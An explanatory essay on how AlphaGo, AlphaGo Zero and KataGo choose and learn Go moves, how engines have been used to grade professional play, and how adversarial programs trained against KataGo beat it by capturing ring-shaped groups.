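In a real game AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. For each move it stores P, the probability from the policy network; N, the number of times the search has tried the move; and Q, the average value of the positions that followed. One simulation works like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q + u, then does the same for the opponent's reply, and so on until it reaches a position that it hasn't explored.
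2. The policy network assigns a P to each legal move there.
3. The value network evaluates the position. The program also makes a rollout, which means that it plays the position out to the end with a fast, crude policy and records who won. AlphaGo averages the two numbers. (Backgammon programs use rollouts too, with dice.)
4. The search goes back along the path, adds 1 to each N and updates each Q.

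When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The term u is a bonus for moves that the search has not tried much:

u = c × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N).

Here c is a constant. For a given total, u is proportional to P/(1 + N), so the search begins with moves that people would play. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, while an untried move's bonus grows with the total. After enough simulations, the search tries even a move with a tiny P.

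In this example with invented numbers, a position has two legal moves. Move A, the conventional one, has P = 0.9999, and its evaluations average 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning. Move B has P = 0.0001, but the positions after it are worth 0.20, which means a 60% chance. The constant c is 5, and an untried move starts with a Q of 0.

| Simulations so far | Q + u for A | Q + u for B | Next move tried |
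| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000, all on A | 0.10 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | A |
| 58,300, all on A | 0.10 + 0.0207 = 0.1207 | 0 + 0.1207 = 0.1207 | B, by a hair |
| 58,301, one of them on B | 0.10 + 0.021 = 0.121 | 0.20 + 0.060 = 0.260 | B |

From then on, B's average of 0.20 keeps it ahead without any bonus, so every further simulation goes to B. It overtakes A in visits after about 116,600 simulations, and AlphaGo plays B. AlphaGo could examine about 60,000 positions a second, so this would take roughly two seconds. The small P delayed the search from trying B but did not affect B's evaluation after that.

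An unlucky rollout can make the delay much longer. Half of each evaluation comes from a single rollout, which is either +1 or −1. If the value network gives B its correct value of 0.20 but the first rollout ends in a loss, B's Q becomes (0.20 − 1)/2 = −0.40. The search would then not try B again until about four million simulations had passed, which takes more than a minute.

Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, is right to ask whether the search might never have sampled P10, since that can happen when the move's prior probability P is small and time is limited. Bailey also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy had learned from human positions. This is plausible, though a policy can be poor at suggesting a move and still win the rollouts that follow it. In either case, AlphaGo found the move by predicting results, and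 the human games only influenced where it looked first.

### Did the move win the game?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, gives a more specific reason to like the move. AlphaGo had already played two unusual moves, 15 and 29, and move 37, a shoulder hit, made them work. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

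Regan disagrees that P10 won the game. He cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. On this account, the game was decided later. Lee had to play the last quarter with one minute per move, and he seemed to stumble for lack of time. Regan does think the move was a psychological blow. It also used up about a sixth of Lee's remaining time, which could have helped AlphaGo even if P10 was slightly worse than P7 on the board.

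American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes Lee as admitting "a very clear loss" in which he never felt that he was leading. It also reports Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the middle of the game, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Regan had heard something similar about AlphaGo's evaluation and saw that this was a problem for his own argument. The claim that Lee was ahead rests on human commentary. Chess programs have found many errors in classic commentaries, and in March 2016 only AlphaGo could check the Go commentators.

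Commentators also tended to count points, while AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Giving up points is not a mistake if the remaining lead is safe, but AlphaGo's move 167 looked like an obvious mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance.

The result doesn't show which account is right. The game lasted another 174 moves after P10, so a strong player could still have won after a poor move, or a weak one lost after a brilliant one. Regan's argument doesn't show whether P10 was a good move either. If Lee did lead later, AlphaGo may have played P10 well and then made a mistake. A move is good if no other move in that position gives a better chance of winning, and a single game provides no information about the moves AlphaGo didn't play.

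### Testing the move itself

A direct test would start from the position after Lee's 36th move, with a strong engine playing both sides. Black would play P10 first in half the games and the best alternative, perhaps P7, in the other half. The engine would need to choose moves with some randomness so that the games differ. Black's win rate after each move would show which was better.

The formula for comparing two groups gives the number of games needed. If Black wins 55% of the games after P10 and 50% after P7, the testers need about 1,560 games with each move. If the win rates are 52% and 50%, they need about 9,800 with each. Many arguments between experts are probably about differences this small. Nobody could notice them from experience, because no professional plays the same middle-game position thousands of times.

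Even this test would measure only how well the move works when that engine plays the rest of the game. P10 might be best for a player who can exploit stones facing the centre, and worse than P7 for an amateur who can't. Because the engine plays both sides, its weaknesses could also distort the result. If White has a refutation that the engine never finds, Black will keep winning after a bad move, much as chess players defending with a knight kept drawing against two bishops.

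People usually defend move 37 indirectly. They use game results to show that an engine is much stronger than the experts, then use the engine to evaluate the move. The engine's evaluation can still be wrong, but the value network learned to predict what the direct test measures, which is the average result of play from a position. Anyone who doubts the prediction can check it by playing games from that position. A professional's opinion may rest on a principle that was never tested this way, such as the rule about the fourth line.

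### How strong was the player?

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. If two players are equal, the chance that a given one of them wins at least four games out of five is

(5 + 1)/2⁵ = 6/32, or about 19%,

since there are five ways to lose exactly one game and one way to lose none. A result that equal players would produce nearly one time in five is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game against Lee runs from 28% to 99.5%, or from about 160 Elo points below him to 920 above. The fifth game was also close until the very end, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*.

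Before the match, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, but those programs were only at the level of strong amateurs. It had also beaten Fan Hui, a professional ranked well below Lee. After the second game, a reasonable observer could still have believed that Lee was the stronger player despite losing twice.

This became very hard to believe within a year. *AlphaGo*, a catalogue of the program's games, lists 60 that an improved version played online between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, under the names Magist and Master. It won all 60 against opponents who included many of the world's best players, and it beat Ke Jie, who was ranked first, three times. A player evenly matched with these opponents would win 60 games in a row less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A player who wins 95% of the time would do it only about once in twenty attempts,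 so the true win rate was very probably above 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points over these opponents.

These were fast games, mostly with 20 or 30 seconds per move, which hurts a person more than a computer. There is less evidence from slower games. The same version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, winning the first game by only half a point, and a player would beat an equal opponent 3–0 one time in eight. Still, for humans to be stronger in slow games, extra thinking time alone would have to reverse the 60–0 result, and none of the slow games showed any sign of that.

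However, the version of AlphaGo that won the 60 games was newer than the one that played move 37 against Lee. DeepMind estimated that the newer version could give the older one three handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, beat the older version 100–0. AlphaGo's play in March 2016 was therefore far from perfect, and some of the moves that won against Lee would have lost against its successors. Later engines can evaluate move 37 more accurately than the program that chose it.

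DeepMind published commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang on all five games, including the estimates AlphaGo made as it played (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). These estimates help explain AlphaGo's choices, but they add almost no evidence that P10 was a good move, because AlphaGo used them to choose it.

A more independent check came in 2019 from KataGo, the Go engine from the first section. KataGo belongs to a generation of engines so strong that Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, took a two-stone handicap when he beat it 2–1 in 2026, a match Lantz discusses in *go lives*. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have exchanged one move and its answer elsewhere on the board, then played the same shoulder hit. This analysis supports the move that sceptical commentators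 had doubted, though not AlphaGo's timing.

I take this as good evidence that P10 was at least a strong move. The evidence comes from one published analysis, which doesn't show how much worse the alternatives were, so P7 might have been nearly as good. KataGo also searches much as AlphaGo does, using a policy network and a value network, so both could make the same mistake. But the experts objected that P10 gave away too much territory, and an engine much better than they are at predicting who wins would have played it anyway.

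### Lee's move 78

The fourth game, on 13 March, shows how badly a very strong player can misjudge a single move. AlphaGo was well ahead when Lee, again White, played move 78 at L11, wedging a stone between Black's stones in the centre. Gu Li called it a divine move. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported Redmond's view that the move was brilliant and had enabled Lee to win, and described AlphaGo's reply as a mistake.

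When AlphaGo made that reply, it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate stayed high until move 87 and then collapsed, so for several moves AlphaGo had relied on an evaluation that its own further search overturned. It played a series of very bad moves from move 87 to move 101, never recovered, and resigned after 180 moves.

The selection rule offers a likely explanation. Google put the chance of a human playing the wedge at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis put AlphaGo's estimate even lower, and inferred that the program had examined few continuations with the wedge before Lee played it. AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next, so it has normally searched the opponent's likely replies in some depth before its turn begins. After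 an unlikely reply, it starts almost from nothing. A small P only delayed AlphaGo in finding move 37, but here it probably meant that the program found a threat too late.

Go players questioned the same day whether the wedge was sound. AlphaGo had answered it at K10. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether White could get anything better than a difficult fight for survival if Black answered at L10 instead. Stronger analysis by several engines has since refuted the wedge, showing that Black keeps the advantage with the right reply.

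Engine analyses have differed on how. In 2018 Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, gave Black a winning chance of more than 80% just before move 78, but its search did not include the wedge in five million simulations. With the wedge on the board, it made the same reply as AlphaGo instead of L10. But when two copies of Leela Zero continued the game, the one playing Black chose a different move from AlphaGo at move 83 and won. This was a direct test of the kind described above, but a single game provides little evidence about the wedge. It does suggest that Black's position was still playable after the reply at K10, and that AlphaGo's later mistakes contributed to its defeat.

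When an engine leaves a surprising move off its list, it may have rejected the move after a long search or, like Leela Zero with the wedge, never searched it. A tester can check by playing the move on the board and having the engine search from there. The move's small P then no longer matters, but the engine can still miss the best reply, as Leela Zero did.

Lee won the game with a wedge that should have failed, so judging the move by the result would have given the wrong answer. It may still have been the right move to play. If Black could win against every White move by replying correctly, all of White's moves were losing in theory, and Lee's best chance was the move AlphaGo was least likely to answer correctly.

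## AlphaGo Zero: learning from wins instead of from masters

AlphaGo guided its search by predicting human moves, which probably made it slow to find Lee's wedge. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned Go by self-play, starting from random moves. DeepMind also trained the same kind of neural network on human games, which gives a direct comparison between learning from experts and learning from results.

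### Predicting professionals and beating them

AlphaGo Zero has a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position, it gives p, a probability for every legal move, and v, a prediction of the result from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The researchers trained one copy for three days to predict the moves in games from the same internet server AlphaGo had learned from. They used self-play to train another copy for three days and, later, a larger network for 40 days. The table shows how these networks did on a separate collection of professional games.

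| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The imitation network predicted more of the professionals' moves, but the self-play network beat it at Go after less than 24 hours of training, with each network guiding a tree search. Grading the two networks by their agreement with professionals would have favored the weaker player.

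The last column gives the average squared error, where predicting even odds for every game would score 0.25. By this measure, the self-play networks predicted the winners of professional games better, although they had never trained on such games. Silver and colleagues write the opposite in the main text, contradicting their own table.

When the researchers compared network designs, they also found that a stronger program could be worse at predicting professional moves. Merging the policy and value networks into one slightly reduced prediction accuracy but added about 600 Elo points to the program's strength. Agreement with professionals was still some guide to strength, since the larger self-play network was stronger than the smaller one and also matched their moves more often.

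The experiment compares two whole training methods, which differ in more than their labels. The imitation network trained on a fixed set of amateur games, while self-play kept producing new games by an ever stronger player. The imitation network also learned a little from results, because the researchers trained it to predict who had won the human games, though they gave this task only a hundredth of the usual weight. A network trained on professional games might have done better, but it would still have run out of stronger players to copy.

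### The training loop

Self-play training repeats these steps:

1. The best network so far plays against itself. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and records π, the share of simulations that went to each move.
2. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to these shares, so that the games differ. After that it plays the move with the most simulations.
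3. When the game ends, the rules decide who won. The program labels every position in the game with z, which is +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it lost.
4. The training procedure draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over.

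The 400 games are an outcome test like those in the first section. A network no better than the old one has about a 2% chance of passing, and one 35 Elo points better passes about half the time.

The adjustments in step 4 reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² contains the result of the game, z. Suppose the side to move wins 60% of the games from some type of position, so z averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since z² is always 1, the average of (z − v)² is 1 − 0.4v + v², which is smallest at v = 0.2. To reduce this term, which doesn't include any expert's opinion of the position, the network has to learn how often each side wins.

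In the term −π·log p, π lists each move's share of the search simulations, and p lists the probability the network predicted for each move. The formula multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If 1,200 simulations went to one move and 400 to another, π is 0.75 and 0.25. A network that gives both moves a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a network that predicts 0.75 and 0.25 has the lowest possible loss, 0.56. To train the imitation network, the researchers used the same formula but took π from the expert labels, setting it to 1 for the move the human had played and to 0 for all the others.

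The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights θ, multiplied by a constant c = 0.0001. It penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

π depends on game results, though it isn't one itself. The search sends more simulations to moves that lead to positions with a high v, and the network learns v by training on z. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the exact result. At first v is meaningless, so the only useful information comes from finished games. Presumably the network first learns to judge positions near the end, which improves the search a little earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening. A tablebase is built backwards in a similar way, but with exact values instead of AlphaGo Zero's estimates.

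During training, the program also mixes random noise into p at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The noise falls mostly on a few moves at a time, so a move to which the network gives almost no probability sometimes gets a proper trial. Without the noise, the search could keep skipping a good move because the network had always given it a low probability.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. Within three days it had found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it later played new versions of some of them more often. It learned surprisingly late how to handle ladders, long chases across the board that people learn about early. Most of what experts taught about Go was evidently sound, since AlphaGo Zero arrived at much of it without ever having seen it.

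### Checking the match results

DeepMind gave each version of AlphaGo a name. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, AlphaGo Lee played move 37, and AlphaGo Master won the 60 online games. The researchers rated them all in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
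| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The 40-day version also played AlphaGo Master at two hours each and won 89–11. Their ratings differ by 327 points, which gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.868,

or about 87 wins in 100 games. The standard deviation is 3.4 wins, so 89 fits well, even though the match was much slower than the tournament. The rating formula printed in the paper has e in place of 10, which would predict only 69 wins, so the researchers evidently used the base-10 version.

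The smaller AlphaGo Zero network won the 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee after three days of training. It ran on 4 specialised chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48, so better hardware doesn't explain the result. With 100 wins out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate starts at 96.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 570 Elo points. The table puts the 40-day version 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. A lead that large means one loss in about 4,100 games, which a 100-game match can't confirm. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation.

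AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data, and it lost to Zero 89–11. Human games clearly weren't necessary for reaching Zero's level, but nobody can tell how much of the score was due to them, because Master also kept AlphaGo's rollouts and hand-designed inputs.

### Where human moves helped

The network trained to imitate human games was stronger at first because it could learn from every human move, whereas an early self-play game yields one result after hundreds of random moves. AlphaGo Zero overtook the imitation network in less than a day. After 36 hours it also overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months.

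Human moves were also useful inside the original AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues reported in 2016 that AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy network that imitated human moves than when it used the one tuned to win. Without search, however, the network tuned to win was stronger. It beat the imitating network in over 80% of their games and won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

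The researchers' explanation is that people choose from a range of promising moves, while tuning for wins concentrates on a single best one. A search needs that range because it may not examine a good move that starts with a very low probability. But for evaluating positions, a value network trained on games played by the network tuned to win worked better than one trained on games played by the imitating network.

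A part that wins more games by itself can make the whole program weaker, so developers have to test each part inside the complete program. AlphaGo Zero probably avoids this problem because it trains its move probabilities, p, to match how the search divides its simulations among several possible moves.

### Does disagreement mean error?

AlphaGo Zero's network chose a different move from the professional in about half the positions. Because AlphaGo Zero is far stronger than any human, a blogger named Gavin inferred that even the best players make suboptimal moves at least half the time. He added that Go is unusually easy to learn from, with simple rules and quick feedback, so experts in more complex fields should err at least as often.

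The inference has the inequality backwards. If AlphaGo Zero always played a best move, professionals would be right whenever they agreed with it, so they would be wrong in *at most* half of the positions. They might never be wrong, since two perfect players who choose at random between two equally good moves agree only half the time. If AlphaGo Zero is sometimes wrong too, the agreement rate sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on how often professionals are wrong.

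The 51.3% also describes the network alone, whose rating of 3,055 is slightly below AlphaGo Fan's, while the superhuman player is the network combined with its search. Even the network trained to imitate people failed to predict 45.7% of professional moves, so most of the disagreement would remain without any difference in skill. Gavin himself also questioned his argument in the comments, because it treats the moves of a game as independent.

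A more informative measure is how much each move lowers the player's chance of winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used an engine to estimate this for nearly a million professional moves, comparing each with the engine's choice. The average drop per move was 3.43 percentage points for players who won their games and 3.88 for those who lost, with medians of 1.66 and 1.92.

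More than half of these moves therefore lower the player's chance of winning by less than two percentage points, which may be within the engine's margin of error. The averages are twice the medians because a minority of moves are far worse. The gap between winners and losers is only 0.45 points per move, but the study covers the first 150 moves, or about 75 for each player. Over those 75 moves the gap adds up to 34 points, enough to turn an even game into an 84% chance of winning. Professionals probably do make a great many errors, most of them too small for a person to notice.

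### Engines as graders of experts

Go players used to trust expert opinion over results. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move at K16 that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, since a move can have a good record just because good players like it, but there was no stronger player at the time who could check his judgment.

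Professional Go players now learn from engines that were trained on game results. Textbooks had long rejected an early invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner, because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played it and left out some of the customary follow-up moves. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reported that this had caused a stir and that at least one professional had already tried it in an official game.

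Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and scored each one as

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

Under this formula, a professional who plays a different but equally good move still scores 100%, whereas a system graded against expert labels loses marks for disagreeing with them, even when its answer is equally good.

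The average quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong engines in 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Over a player's 30 moves in that part of the game, this adds up to 18 points against an opponent who hasn't improved. Before the engines, the first move in each game that created a sequence never seen before was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse.

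Memorising engine moves can't explain all of the professionals' improvement. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose after move 20 as well, by which time 99% of games have reached a new sequence.

Other studies also suggest that strong engines improve human play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared professionals' moves before and after a strong engine appeared. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, they found a gain that levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years and was larger for younger players. The review also describes a natural experiment with Korean players who had no access to an engine during their army service. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is better evidence that engines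 caused the improvement than the before-and-after comparison, because it compares the two groups over the same years.

KataGo's grades may be misleading because the players have studied with KataGo or related programs. Copying its mistakes would also raise their grades. The players' game results can't show whether they have improved, because professionals who play one another win half their games on average in any year, however much they all improve.

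Two findings make the worry less serious. Winners' moves got better grades than losers' moves in the 2020 study, so the grades reflect results between humans. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Copying may explain the steep rise in matches from 2017, but players in earlier centuries had no engine to copy. People and a program that had learned without them were apparently converging on the same good moves.

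Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. This doesn't contradict the gains in quality, since he concentrated on the first two moves of each game and a common opening isn't necessarily a bad one.

### The claim beyond games

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning from consequences can take AI beyond human knowledge in many other fields. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn by trial and error. They object to training on human prejudgement, their term for an expert's rating of an action before anyone has seen its results. A system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue, so the ceiling described in the first section applies to training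 too.

Under their distinction, some human reports count as outcomes. Someone who has eaten a cake and reports whether it was tasty is describing a consequence, while an expert who rates the recipe is prejudging it.

For the claim to hold, a system would need to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act on its surroundings and observe them, receive rewards that come from those surroundings, and plan in terms of what its actions cause. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is a sufficient basis for building such a system. Their best example outside games is AlphaProof, a program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a formal proof is much like a game, because a computer can check it by fixed rules, immediately and without harming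 anyone.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not move from simulations, where one precise reward defines success, to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They propose combining measurements according to what the user wants. A health assistant might learn from resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. But a lower heart rate isn't the same as better health, and a satisfied user may be mistaken, so the problem of defining success is only partly solved. They expect trial and error to correct badly chosen rewards in many cases, but they don't guarantee it. Trial and error works best where mistakes do little harm, as in Go.

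The supply of results also matters. AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 every second. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which can't be completed overnight. In a trial that counts deaths at 90 days, each patient's result takes three months and is a single yes or no, like the game result z.

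## KataGo: where a superhuman win rate misleads

AlphaGo Zero's millions of self-play games showed how well it played against itself. Results like these can miss a serious weakness if the opponent never exploits it, as happened with KataGo, another Go engine. Judging by its ordinary results, KataGo is far stronger than any human. But in 2022 researchers trained a program that beat it in 97% of their games, even though the same program loses to beginners.

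KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu, an American computer scientist, released in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. To speed up learning, Wu also trained its network to predict things that don't affect its choice of move, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. The version the researchers attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

### How KataGo got a superhuman rating

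Most of the evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from games between programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, linked those games to a list that rates professionals by their results. The top human on the list had 3,845 points at the time. Their estimate for the 2022 version of KataGo went as follows:

1. Another engine, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. It ran 80,000 simulations of tree search per move. The researchers assumed that it would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, counted this as a lead of 400 points, and gave it 4,245.
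2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. An early KataGo was slightly stronger than this later version when both searched equally, so it also gets 4,395 at 80,000 simulations.
4. With only 1,600 simulations, the early KataGo drops by about 834 points. The 2022 network playing without any search won just 27 of 3,200 games against it, a further gap of about 823 points. The 2022 network alone is therefore at 4,395 − 834 − 823 = 2,738, the level of a weak professional.
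5. A search of 512 simulations per move adds 1,762 points, for a total of 4,500.

That is 655 points above the best human, or an expected score of about 98%.

Only step 1 involves humans, and the evidence there is limited. As the researchers point out, twenty wins in a row are compatible with a true win rate of 83%. That rate corresponds to a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. Even with an error of one or two hundred points, though, KataGo would be well ahead of everyone.

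The calculation also assumes that rating differences add up. If A is 400 points above B and B is 200 points above C, then A should do as well against C as a 600-point lead predicts. Wang and colleagues say their estimate depends on this assumption, and the rest of their study shows that it can fail badly.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The researchers trained a program they call the adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search differed from AlphaGo Zero's by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The search therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo, even if any other opponent would punish them.

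An adversary that starts by playing randomly loses every game to a strong engine and has little to learn from, so its training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but on a technicality. KataGo passed too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo.

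The new adversary exploits a real flaw in KataGo's play, which is that it is bad at judging when a large, ring-shaped group of stones is in danger. The adversary gets KataGo to form such a group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A person of KataGo's usual strength would easily have saved the stones.

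More search helps KataGo, but not enough to protect it from the adversary. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the ban on passing. The adversary used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%, so the adversary's true win rate was very probably still above half. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

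A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Adding that to KataGo's 4,500 would give the adversary more than 5,100, well over a thousand above the best human. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it on an online server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

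People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it constantly, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal games, and in self-play both sides have the same weakness, so neither tries to exploit it. Other engines are vulnerable too. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the method to beat both engines and several others.

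### Attempts to fix the weakness

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo running only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games, with KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. It still won by capturing ring-shaped groups, but in a slightly different way.

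Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more determined defence would hold. They tried three:

- **More examples of the attack.** They attacked the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of Wu's special training as the one from May 2023.
- **Repeated rounds.** They alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds.
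- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might make it hard to recognise a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. By their estimate it reached the level of the best humans.

New adversaries beat all three.

| Program under attack | Its simulations per move | Won by a new adversary |
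| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so comparing them doesn't show how much search helps. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. The 42% came from the last adversary in the series, which had trained for longer. The 91% came from an adversary that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason, while all the others used some form of the ring.

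Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, and the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had already played. But the defence didn't carry over to small variations in the ring or the stones inside it, which make no difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may settle on a way of judging groups that fails for rings. They have ruled out the convolutional network as the cause, but they haven't tested the self-play explanation directly.

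The defences made attacks harder, and training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. So far, though, a program that has beaten every opponent it has met can still lose to one trained later.

### Why one rating can't show this

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this. For any three players,

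(R_A − R_B) + (R_B − R_C) + (R_C − R_A) = 0,

and each difference is 400 times the logarithm of the odds that the first player of the pair wins. The three logarithms must therefore add up to zero, which means that the three odds multiplied together must equal 1. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three odds are greater than 1, and so is their product.

DeepMind's published results for the original AlphaGo already contained a milder case. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) found a cycle among two versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network and the other only its policy network, and Zen, a commercial Go program. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the measured win rates with those predicted by Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three.

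| Pairing | Measured | Elo | Extended Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-only beats policy-only | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-only beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value-only | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. In the third, it predicts the right winner but a fairly close match, when the match is actually completely one-sided.

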